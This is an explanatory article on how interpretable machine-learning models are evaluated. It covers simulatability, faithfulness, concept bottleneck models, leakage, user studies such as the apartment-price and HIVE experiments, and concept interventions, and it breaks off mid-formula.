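# Transparency and intervenability: how interpretable models are tested

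## What transparency, interpretability and intervenability mean

Neural networks classify images or text through long chains of arithmetic, in which nothing corresponds to what a person would recognise as a reason. Some researchers therefore build explanation-based models, whose output follows from, or at least comes with, an intermediate explanation that a person can read, such as a list of named properties, a few example images or a passage of written reasoning. They tend to claim that these models offer transparency and intervenability. Transparency is the degree to which a person can follow how the model gets from input to output. Intervenability is the degree to which the output improves when someone corrects part of the explanation.

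Suppose a model of this kind receives a photograph of a bird with a striped chest. It first produces a list of properties, including "striped chest: absent", and then computes the wrong species from that list. A birdwatcher who cannot name the species, but can see the stripes, changes that entry to "present". The model repeats its last step and gives the right species. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) shows real photographs where replacing one group of related properties corrected the species in this way.

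One success like this is weak evidence for either claim. The birdwatcher may not know why those properties indicate that species, and the number for "striped chest" may depend more on the branch the bird sits on than on its chest. The next correction might have no effect. Researchers also use "transparency", "interpretability" and "intervenability" to mean different things, so the terms need careful definition before any test makes sense.

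### Three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that many papers call a model interpretable without saying what they mean. He distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent.

The strictest kind of transparency is simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers that training fixes) and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is vague, but he thinks the limits of human capacity keep the vagueness within bounds. A decision tree, which sorts a case by a series of yes/no questions, can be enormous even when the path that any one case takes through it is short. Someone could then simulate a single decision without being able to survey the whole model.

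Decomposability asks for less. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own, as when one node of a tree reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure and leaves the finished model aside. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a unique solution. Nobody can offer that guarantee for deep networks. (Humans, Lipton remarks, have none of the three.)

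Lipton doubts the common assumption among researchers that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are transparent by nature. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep tree, could be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a weight with an obvious meaning can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Linear models also often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of deep networks, and those features are no longer intelligible individually.

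The bird classifier shows that a model can be transparent in one sense but not in another. In the version that Koh and colleagues built, the last step is linear and maps 112 properties to 200 species with 22,400 weights. Each weight has a plain meaning, such as how strongly a black wing counts towards a crow, so this step does well on decomposability, but hardly anyone could hold all the weights in mind. The earlier step, from pixels to properties, is an opaque deep network, so any transparency the model has is limited to the step from properties to species.

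### Testing interpretability, with and without people

Interpretability is a looser term than transparency. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to explain or present in terms that a human understands. For Lipton, a model can be interpretable through transparency or through post-hoc explanation, which a second procedure adds after the model has produced its output. Neither definition includes a unit of measurement. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought much of the field relied on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed sorting experiments into three levels by how close each comes to real use.

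At the most demanding level, called application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real job. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the model's help, and the experimenter checks whether the explanations lead them to catch more errors. The natural comparison is an explanation written by another human. If a method's explanations can't help nearly as much as those do, the method has a problem even if users like it. Such experiments are slow and expensive because they require experts' time.

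Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input with its explanation and predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would need to change for the model to give a different one.

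Functionally-grounded evaluation, the least demanding level, involves no people. The researcher counts something, such as the number of rules, and treats the count as a stand-in for interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the stand-in. Such counts are still used. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) scores the interpretability of formulas by, among other things, how many nodes they contain and how deeply they nest, and cites earlier work for the principle that brevity helps comprehension. It also assumes that the user understands each symbol, and concedes that a compact formula full of unintelligible symbols would not be interpretable. The assumption matters because these counts don't measure whether anyone knows what the symbols stand for.

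### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Asking people which explanation they prefer raises a different problem, because they may prefer one that has little to do with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Their example is a system in which one component makes the decision and another, trained on human-written justifications, writes a justification for it. This training rewards text that sounds like a good reason, without requiring it to reflect how the decision was made.

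An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Lipton recounts a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned less risk to patients who also had asthma. The explanation "asthma lowers the risk" would have been faithful to the model but would have seemed absurd to any doctor. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk. The implausible explanation is useful here because it could alert doctors to this problem. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, argue more generally that a faithful explanation that makes no sense to people is evidence of a fault in the model. A plausible but unfaithful explanation gives the reader no reason to look further, and Jacovi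 and Goldberg think it may be the worst case.

Faithfulness is much harder to measure than plausibility. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models. The levels of evaluation help somewhat. Pinto and Paquette argue that forward simulation is relevant to faithfulness, because people could hardly predict a model's outputs from an explanation that misdescribed it. But they note that with a simple enough model, participants can succeed by mechanically applying its parameters, without knowing what the inputs mean or what the model is for.

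A model can give faithful explanations without being transparent. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, start with a lender that must give rejected applicants a true reason but wants to keep its model secret, since a competitor who collects enough explanations could rebuild it. Their models are sets of rules, and the lender refuses a loan to any applicant who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. They call an explanation faithful if it includes every condition of a rule that the applicant satisfies. It may also include other conditions that the applicant meets.

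Suppose a lender's model refuses applicants under the rule "income below 5K". A refused 19-year-old may receive the explanation "income below 5K and age 20 or under". This explanation is faithful under the definition, and Zhong and colleagues defend it by observing that the lender could split its rule into one for applicants aged 20 and under and one for older applicants without changing any decisions. Their method picks the extra conditions so that the explanation, within a length limit, covers as few people in the lender's data as possible. It gives every refused applicant a true reason while hiding how the model works as a whole.

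The defence works for the question "why was this person refused?" but less well for "what would have to change?" Our nineteen-year-old might reasonably infer that turning 21 will help, but it will not, because the income rule applies at any age. Zhong and colleagues would attach a notice that other reasons for refusal may exist, which reduces the problem without removing it. An explanation can be faithful in their sense and still contain entries that can be changed without affecting the output, which is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to correct a model through its explanation.

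### The concept bottleneck model

Intervenability means being able to make this kind of correction. (In data protection law and practice, the word names a different goal, roughly that people can have the data held about them corrected or erased.) The design that researchers have tested most directly for intervenability is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which the bird classifier used.

A concept is a named property that a person can recognise in the input. A CBM has two parts, which Koh and colleagues write as

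y = f(g(x)).

Here x is the input, such as the photograph. The function g turns it into a score for each concept, a number for how likely the concept is to be present. The function f, the task head, turns the scores into the label y. Since f receives only the scores, a person who overwrites one controls that part of its input. Researchers call this an intervention. It changes only a value inside the model, so correcting a score can improve the prediction even if the concept does not cause the label. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it.

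They describe three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent.** Each part learns separately from the true concept labels: g learns to predict them from the photograph, and f learns to predict the species from them. The two meet only at test time, when f has to work with the imperfect scores of g.
- **Sequential.** First g learns as before. Then f learns from the scores that g actually produces, errors included.
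- **Joint.** Both parts learn together, by minimising the error on the label plus λ times the error on the concepts. A small λ lets the concept scores drift towards whatever helps the label. As λ approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary network, and as it grows very large the result approaches sequential training.

The training method determines what kind of input f learns from. An independently trained head learns only from true concept values, which are what a person supplies when correcting an entry. A jointly trained head learns from scores that were partly optimized to improve its predictions. How this difference affects corrections has to be measured.

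Most of the measurements use Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph is labelled for 312 yes/no attributes, such as wing colour or beak shape. The labels came from crowdworkers with no expertise in birds, and are noisy. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, for example, every crow gets that label. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112 concepts. All training photographs of a species therefore have the same concept labels, even those in which a wing is out of sight.

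On CUB, the independent and sequential models named the wrong species for 24.0% and 24.3% of the test photographs. The joint model, with λ at 0.01, was wrong on 19.9%, and a standard network without concept training on 17.5%. The bottleneck therefore lowers accuracy somewhat, and joint training recovers most of the loss. The error rate on individual concepts was only about 3%, which is good but less impressive than it sounds, because on average only about one concept label in ten is positive. A model that always answered "absent" would be wrong on only about 10%.

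### Three variations

Later designs try to recover the lost accuracy or to avoid the need for so many labels. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) represents each concept with a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score. The network computes two vectors per concept from the photograph, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and passes on the mixture p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻, where p is the predicted probability that the concept is present. A correction sets p to 1 or 0, so the task head receives only c⁺ or only c⁻. That vector still depends on the photograph and can carry far more information than whether the concept is present.

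A post-hoc CBM starts from an already trained network. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) uses example images with and without a concept to find the direction inside the network that separates them. An image's position along that direction is its concept score, and a linear head learns to make predictions from the scores. If there are no labelled examples, a network such as CLIP, which represents images and text in a common space, can supply the direction from the concept's name.

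The third variation adds a residual, an unnamed channel that carries information to the output, bypassing the concepts. In tests by Yuksekgonul and colleagues on CIFAR100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the original network reached 70.1% accuracy, the post-hoc bottleneck 52.0%, and the bottleneck with a residual 68.0%. Koh and colleagues had already recognized the problem that such a channel may carry its own version of the concept a person is trying to correct.

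In that last result, 16 percentage points of accuracy came through a channel that nobody can read. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that their residual mostly acts where the bottleneck is wrong, but acknowledge that it may dominate where the concepts are insufficient. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes a general trade-off in which the extra channel raises accuracy but lowers interpretability, since predictions may then rest on information that the named concepts don't represent. A reader who sees only such a model's concept list cannot tell how much of the decision those concepts account for.

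### Missing concepts and leakage

Residuals exist because concept lists are often too short. A concept set is incomplete when the photograph contains information about the label that the concepts do not. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues treat the 112 attributes of CUB as complete. For contrast, they built a task from photographs of celebrities with 256 classes and six yes/no concepts. Six such concepts allow only 64 combinations, so a head that received only the true answers could not tell all 256 classes apart.

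Models can beat that limit through leakage, which is task information that concept scores carry beyond what the named concepts contain. For example, a network might give "striped chest" a score of 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another, though both have stripes. Both scores mean that stripes are present, but the task head can use the difference to tell the species apart. A person who reads "striped chest: present" won't see that difference. A score can also carry information about a different concept, so the score for "striped chest" might partly reflect the beak.

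Independent training limits leakage because the head learns from yes/no labels and so cannot learn to use the decimals in the concept scores. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that this also reduces accuracy, since the two parts cannot adapt to each other during training. Fitting the bottleneck afterwards does not eliminate leakage either. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), the vectors from an image-and-text network may hold extra information about the task, which then enters the scores.

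Most of the literature treats leakage as a defect. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so a model without any leakage will often be too inaccurate to use, and that some leakage is benign if the model still responds properly to corrections. This seems partly right, since even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its label when the concept set is incomplete. But when such a model makes a mistake because a concept is missing, its concept list still shows everything the head received. A leaky model may get the same cases right for reasons that the list does not show, which makes it less transparent even if every correction works.

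Calling a model interpretable is a testable claim only if we can say what observation would show that the property is absent. Espinosa Zarlenga makes a related complaint, that nobody can refute the charge that leakage makes a model uninterpretable until the critics say which measure they mean. For the bird classifier, if people who see the concept list predict the model's output no better than people who do not, the list has not made the model transparent to them. If a birdwatcher enters true values and the species error stays the same or rises, the model is not intervenable in the sense its makers intended. For a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, such an observation would be an answer that stays the same after someone rewrites the reasoning to support a different one.

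## Can people predict what a transparent model will do?

Someone who can follow how a model gets from input to output should be able to predict its output for a new case. Forward simulation tests this directly by asking participants to guess the output from the input and any explanation. Accurate guesses are evidence of something close to Lipton's simulatability, although participants can make close guesses without stepping through the calculation.

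People who build interpretable models usually want users to do more than predict a model's output accurately. They hope that users who understand a model will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues measured all three abilities in one series of experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018).

### The apartment-price experiments

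The four experiments had 3,800 participants, all from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not choose afterwards which comparisons to present as predictions. Participants used a linear model to help them estimate the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. They could see eight features of each apartment, including floor area, number of bedrooms and distance from the subway.

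The model came in two versions, one using all eight features and the other only two. Some participants saw the coefficients, or weights, of the features. For the others the model was a black box that displayed only its prediction. Crossing these two factors gives four groups. The two-feature version computed

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000,

so an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet came out at $1,015,000. The researchers picked apartments for which both versions gave the same prediction after rounding to the nearest $100,000, with one exception near the end. What varied between groups was therefore almost entirely how much of the model they could see. A fifth group had no model.

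After ten practice apartments, participants worked through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction m, and then estimated the actual price themselves. The simulation error is the gap between m and their guess about the model, and the deviation is the gap between m and their own price estimate. A small deviation is usually sensible because the model was more accurate on average than the participants, but a large one is better when the model is badly wrong.

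In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, the group that saw two coefficients had a clearly smaller simulation error than the other groups (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). The group that saw all eight did worst, even compared with people who saw none. Lipton had suspected that a linear model with thousands of inputs might be hard to follow, but in this experiment people had trouble with eight.

People who could simulate the model better did not follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, how far participants' estimates were from the model's did not differ significantly between the group that saw two coefficients and the group with the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5). The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one. Participants who saw the two coefficients reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point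 on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

The last two apartments tested whether people would catch a large mistake caused by the high coefficient for bathrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which sold for $649,000 although the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. This is the exception on which the two versions disagreed. The other was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which both versions priced at about $1.5 million.

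On the invented apartment, participants who saw the model's coefficients stayed closer to its inflated price than those who did not (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). On the real apartment, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they deviated from the model's price. People with a model made larger errors on this apartment than people without one, even though the model improved estimates of ordinary apartments.

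New York prices are unusual, so participants might not have known which prices were plausible. A second experiment with 750 new people therefore divided the prices by ten, which brought them close to the American median. The group that saw two coefficients was again the best at predicting the model's output, but followed the model no more closely than the other groups did. People who saw coefficients also again corrected the model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment less than those who didn't (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001).

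### Why visible coefficients could hide a mistake

This last result is surprising, because anyone who knows that each bathroom adds $350,000 can work out what went wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used that reasoning to design the two apartments. But they were looking for cases where the model would fail, while their participants were pricing one apartment after another.

They suggest two explanations. One is information overload. People who are shown many numbers about the model have less attention left for the apartment, so they overlook its odd layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay near a number they can already see. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess about the model while they made their final estimate. Those who simulated the model well had just entered a price that was far too high, which may have pulled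 their final estimate up. Participants with a black box tended to guess too low, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, and this low guess may have pulled their final estimate in the right direction.

The third experiment changed the anchor by having 1,000 people estimate all twelve prices before they heard of any model. They later revised those estimates with their first numbers in view. Showing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference to how far people corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment (p = 0.847). Another measure of how much people followed the model was how far they moved from their first estimate toward its prediction, as a share of the distance between the two. Again, there was no significant difference between the two-coefficient group and the eight-feature black-box group (p = 0.205).

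The fourth experiment, with 800 people, separated the two explanations. It removed the anchor by dropping the step in which participants guess the model's prediction. It used only the two-feature model and two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Half the participants also saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, as before, people who saw coefficients corrected the model less than people who did not, on both apartments (p < 0.001). With the warning, the difference was no longer significant for either apartment (p = 0.996 and p = 0.101).

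Anchoring on a simulated price can't explain the effect in this experiment, because participants hadn't simulated one. Overload fits better, but the evidence for it is indirect, because the warning told people where to look and would have helped them whatever their reason for missing the unusual layout. It's also unclear how far the finding extends beyond laypeople and a single linear model. An estate agent might have immediately noticed three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment, whether or not the coefficients were shown.

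I think the results make more sense given that people need to know the model's rule to simulate it, but need to know about apartments to catch its mistakes. Displaying the model's coefficients doesn't teach them about apartments.

### Networks that explain by resemblance

Unlike a linear model, an image classifier has no rule that can fit on a screen. Prototype networks instead explain a label by presenting part of the image as similar to part of a stored example. The best-known design, ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns ten prototypes for each of the 200 species in the CUB bird photographs.

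An ordinary convolutional network first turns the photograph into a grid of vectors, one for each region. ProtoPNet then compares every vector z in the grid with every prototype p, which is a vector of the same length, by computing

s(z, p) = log((‖z − p‖ + 1) / (‖z − p‖ + ε)).

Here ‖z − p‖ is the distance between the two vectors and ε is a small positive number. The score is highest when the vectors are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest score anywhere in the image. A final layer computes a weighted sum of these scores for each species, and the network predicts the species with the highest sum.

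Towards the end of training, the designers replace each prototype with the nearest vector from a training photograph of its species, so that they can show it to a person. The user can then see the patch the vector came from next to the matching patch of the new photograph.

A person can learn something from the pair only if they can see how the two patches resemble each other. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) say that patches should look similar to a human if and only if they are similar for the network. They found failures in both directions.

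For the first direction, they took photographs that the network classified correctly and added noise too faint for a person to notice, tuned to move a prototype's best match to another part of the image. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head had matched the head of the bird in the photograph, but after the change it matched the stomach even more strongly. The network still predicted the correct species in these examples.

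Hoffmann and colleagues measured how often this is possible by trying to move the five strongest prototypes in each of 200 photographs, counting a success if at least one moved. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one underlying network and 93.0% with another. Training on deliberately perturbed images lowered these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on normal photographs by about 20 percentage points.

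The test of the other direction matters more in practice, because few users will meet noise designed to fool them. The researchers applied heavy JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces, to the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species. They then gave the trained network test photographs with and without compression. The two versions of a photograph look almost identical to a person, but the similarity scores dropped sharply without compression. For one of the networks, accuracy was 80.2% on test photographs compressed in the same pattern as the training set and 44.8% on uncompressed ones.

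The displayed explanation still paired a patch of one bird with a patch of another, and didn't show that compression mattered. A user who relied on these pairs would have predicted the same output for both versions of a photograph, and would often have been wrong. Compressing random training images made the scores much more stable, and the same network then reached 76.3% on uncompressed photographs. But this remedy requires the developer to already know about the misleading cue, which a user can't discover from the prototypes.

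### Can explanations reveal a wrong prediction?

Even if a network measures similarity differently from people, its explanations could still be useful if they look less convincing when its predicted label is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 950 participants, in 19 studies of about 50 people each. It compared ProtoPNet with three other methods. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each branch whether the image contains that branch's prototype. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image and displays it as a heatmap for each class. GradCAM, a post-hoc method, highlights the regions that influenced an ordinary network's prediction.

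In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four candidate predictions, each with an explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers left out the species names so participants had to rely on the explanations. The results for bird photographs were as follows.

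| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right choice out of four, when the model was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

ProtoPNet's explanations carried some information, since participants believed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. But they still believed more than half of the wrong ones. The 54.5% in the last column is well above chance, but it covers only photographs that the network had classified correctly. When Kim and colleagues repeated the task with misclassified photographs, success fell to 32.0% for BagNet and 26.4% for GradCAM. They did not repeat it for the prototype networks, so the 54.5% doesn't show whether prototypes help people find the right answer when the network is wrong.

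For BagNet and GradCAM, the researchers also asked participants which of the four options the model had predicted, which is a form of forward simulation. BagNet always predicts the class with the strongest heatmap, so participants only had to pick the reddest heatmap. They identified BagNet's prediction for 50.4% of the photographs it had classified correctly and 30.0% of those it had misclassified. The four heatmaps looked too much alike for people to apply the rule by eye.

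Participants shown ProtoTree's explanations could similarly follow their structure but not judge the resemblances in them. They understood how simple decision trees work, scoring 86.5% on questions about one. But when the researchers asked them to name the first step in ProtoTree's explanation that they disagreed with, their answers distinguished right from wrong predictions no better than chance (52.8%).

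Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar the matched patches were. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, there was no significant relationship either, with rank correlations of −0.25 (p = 0.49) and −0.52 (p = 0.12) in two studies. But correlations of that size with such high p-values imply only about ten data points, so a real relationship could easily have gone undetected. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence that the model's similarity scores differ from human judgments of similarity.

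*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for hiding the similarity scores and sorting the prototypes by class, which is not how these networks process an image. It also objects that people give unreliable answers when they must rate vague qualities on a fine scale. The first objection describes HIVE accurately. A full ProtoPNet explanation for one prediction contains ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, scores and weights, and Kim and colleagues cut most of this after pilot studies.

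I doubt that restoring the numbers would fix the explanations. A participant who saw all the scores and weights could add them up and name the predicted species without looking at a bird. They would simulate the model perfectly, but the numbers would not help them judge whether the patches really look alike, which users have to believe to accept the explanation.

### Inference equivariance

Each of these experiments uses its own measure of understanding. In *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025) propose a general mathematical definition based on predicting a model. They introduce it with Donald Duck, who has lost the manual for his thermostat, which has a wheel and a numeric display. When he turns the wheel to 6, the display drops to 1 and he is too hot. After some trial and error, he can predict his comfort in two ways. He can let the thermostat respond and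 interpret the display, or he can interpret the wheel position as "high heat" and work out the rest himself. If both routes always lead to the same answer, he understands the thermostat well enough to predict it.

The definition itself is simplest in the version by Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's variables into terms that the user understands. The model is interpretable to this user if, for every input x,

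τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

On the left, the model computes an output and the user translates it. On the right, the user translates the input and reasons to an output. Agreement between the two sides is called inference equivariance. It depends on the user, and it comes in degrees because the two sides may agree for some inputs and not for others. This seems to have been the case for the apartment participants with a black box, who wrongly expected the model to allow for the layout of the three-bathroom apartment.

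Checking the equation for every input is usually impossible. With n yes/no inputs there are 2ⁿ cases, so an image of 10 × 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues, who give this example, wrongly claim that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰. Still, a computer that checked a billion cases per second would need about 40 trillion years. An experiment with twelve apartments can therefore only sample a user's understanding, and a good score on ordinary cases may not carry over to unusual ones.

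Concepts can reduce the number of steps this check takes. If a model's output depends on the input only through K concepts, and each concept means the same to the user as in the model, the check can run through combinations of concepts instead of pixels, and each combination covers every image that shares it. Barbiero and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the number of steps falls below the exponential number needed for the original inputs exactly when such a smaller set of concepts exists and its translation between model and user preserves meaning. A residual channel would break the first condition because it bypasses the concepts.

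Using concepts can still leave too many cases to check. The bird classifier from the previous section has 112 concepts, which allow 2¹¹² combinations, or about 5 × 10³³, more than the number of cases for the 100-pixel image. Barbiero and colleagues therefore also recommend breaking the model into simple steps that each use only a few concepts. A step with five yes/no concepts has only 32 cases, which a person could check.

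Another limitation of the basic equation is that it compares only the final answers. The concept-based version also requires the intermediate concepts to match, but even this test can fail if the translation is free to adapt to the model. Suppose a model uses two concepts with Latin names, "unum" (one) and "nulla" (zero), to decide whether a digit is even. Because of a quirk in training, "unum" is active for pictures of zero and "nulla" for pictures of one. A user who has learned to swap the meanings of the two names will predict every output correctly. The model therefore passes with both concepts mislabelled, and someone who takes the names at face value will misread it.

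In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) call a user's ability to predict the output "essential (but not enough)". They add three requirements. The model should discard details irrelevant to the task, its concepts should mean what they mean to people, and its structure should be one the user can reason about. None of these requirements concerns whether the model is right. A user who can apply the apartment formula fully meets the prediction requirement, even though the formula overprices a third bathroom by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

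### Simulation in recent studies

Several studies from 2026 use forward simulation to test explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats it as a minimal requirement and warns that success may not carry over to how well people and models perform together. Neither expertise nor visual intuition helps with its task, so participants can beat chance only if they understand something of the model's rule. The apartment experiments lacked this useful control, so anyone with a rough idea of property prices could come close to the model's prediction without understanding the model. *CoAX* (2026), which builds a computational model of how people reason during forward simulation, likewise calls understanding the AI's predictions a prerequisite for effective teamwork.

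The apartment experiments raise some doubt about whether prediction is "necessary". In the fourth experiment, people who used a black box caught the mistake more often than people who saw the two coefficients, although the earlier experiments suggest that the black-box group would have been worse at simulating the model. People may need to be able to predict a model for some kinds of teamwork, such as planning around its usual behavior, but it seems they can notice an absurd output without this ability.

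Studies differ in what participants must predict. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) distinguishes guesses that match the AI model from guesses that match the simpler model used to explain it. When the explanation is unfaithful, a guess can match the simpler model but not the AI model, so a participant may understand the explanation perfectly and still misjudge the AI. The same study includes counterfactual simulation, in which participants change one attribute of a case to obtain a different prediction. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which examines explanations of language models, the same term means predicting how the model will respond to an altered input after seeing the original input, output and explanation. Scores on such different tasks are not comparable, so the studies don't give a single answer on whether explanations help people predict models.

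Both versions of counterfactual simulation change the input and leave the explanation alone. A birdwatcher who corrects "striped chest" edits the explanation instead, and may create a combination of concept scores that the model never produces by itself. Someone could correctly anticipate the model's species prediction from every concept list it generates and still be wrong about an edited list.

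## Does correcting a concept improve the prediction?

A birdwatcher can correct a model's concept by changing "striped chest" to "present", and anyone who knows the species can check whether the prediction improves. Researchers run this check on thousands of test cases, using the dataset's labels in place of a birdwatcher. They replace some of the model's concept scores with the true values from those labels, recompute the output and count the remaining errors.

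### Knee X-rays and birds

The usual design comes from Koh and colleagues, who tested it on birds and knee X-rays. The 36,369 X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which collects data on people at risk of osteoarthritis. The models estimated the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 using ten concepts that radiologists also use to grade knees, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The researchers report the root mean square error, which has the same units as the grades and gives extra weight to large errors.

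They first used a separate set of X-rays to put the ten concepts in a fixed order. Then they corrected the first concept on every test X-ray, then the first two, and so on up to all ten, and plotted the error at each step. The left end of this plot, called the intervention curve, is the model's error without corrections, and the right end is the error that remains when all ten concepts are correct. If the curve falls steeply, a few corrections remove much of the error.

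Correcting two concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Before any correction, the independently trained model had a slightly higher error (0.435) than the sequential and joint models (both 0.418). With all ten concepts corrected, it had the lowest error. This fits how the models were trained, since it was the only one whose task head had learned from true concept values.

Corrections can also make predictions worse. Koh and colleagues trained one joint model with λ at 0.01, which gave the concepts too little weight relative to the grade on this task. When they replaced its concept scores with the true values, the error rose slightly. The task head had learned to use scores that no longer matched the concepts they were named after, so it was not suited to the true values.

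The form of the task head also affects how much corrections help. Koh and colleagues replaced their three-layer head with a linear one and found that corrections helped less, although both versions were about equally accurate before any correction. They could not explain this. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* offers a likely explanation: corrections help more when the head's formula matches the true relation between concepts and label. One test was to compute the horizontal position of a pendulum from its angle θ. A method that searches for formulas recovered 8·sin(θ) + 10, and its error fell to nearly zero once the angle was correct. A head that computes the wrong function will still give wrong answers when every concept is correct, so a weak response to corrections does not always mean that the concept scores are wrong.

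In the bird test, Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts together, because someone who reports the colour of a wing settles "black wing", "red wing" and several other entries at once. This grouped the 112 concepts into 28 sets. They corrected the sets in random order and skipped any part of the bird that the photograph did not show. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several sets had been corrected. The independent model again responded best to the corrections.

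The researchers also had to choose what value to enter when correcting a concept. In the sequential and joint bird models, the task head receives raw scores that can be any number, so no single value means "present". The researchers used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". They suspected that this workaround made corrections less effective, and retrained the joint model to pass on probabilities between 0 and 1. Its error before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but corrections worked better.

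### Which concept to correct first

Correcting concepts in a random order wastes most of the corrections. The bird models got about 3% of the 112 concepts wrong, or three to four per photograph, so a concept picked at random was usually right already. When a person supplies the values, each one takes that person's time. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) therefore uses a policy that chooses which attribute to ask about next without knowing its value beforehand. The idea is that many people can report the length of a beak even if they cannot name the bird.

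Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several rules for choosing which concept to correct. The simplest picks the concept whose score is closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. Another picks the concept that contributes most to the output. It multiplies the predicted score ĉ by the derivative ∂f/∂ĉ, which measures how strongly the output changes with that score, and sums the absolute values over all classes.

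A more elaborate rule considers both values that the concept could turn out to have. It computes

s = (1 − ĉ)·D(y₀ ‖ y) + ĉ·D(y₁ ‖ y).

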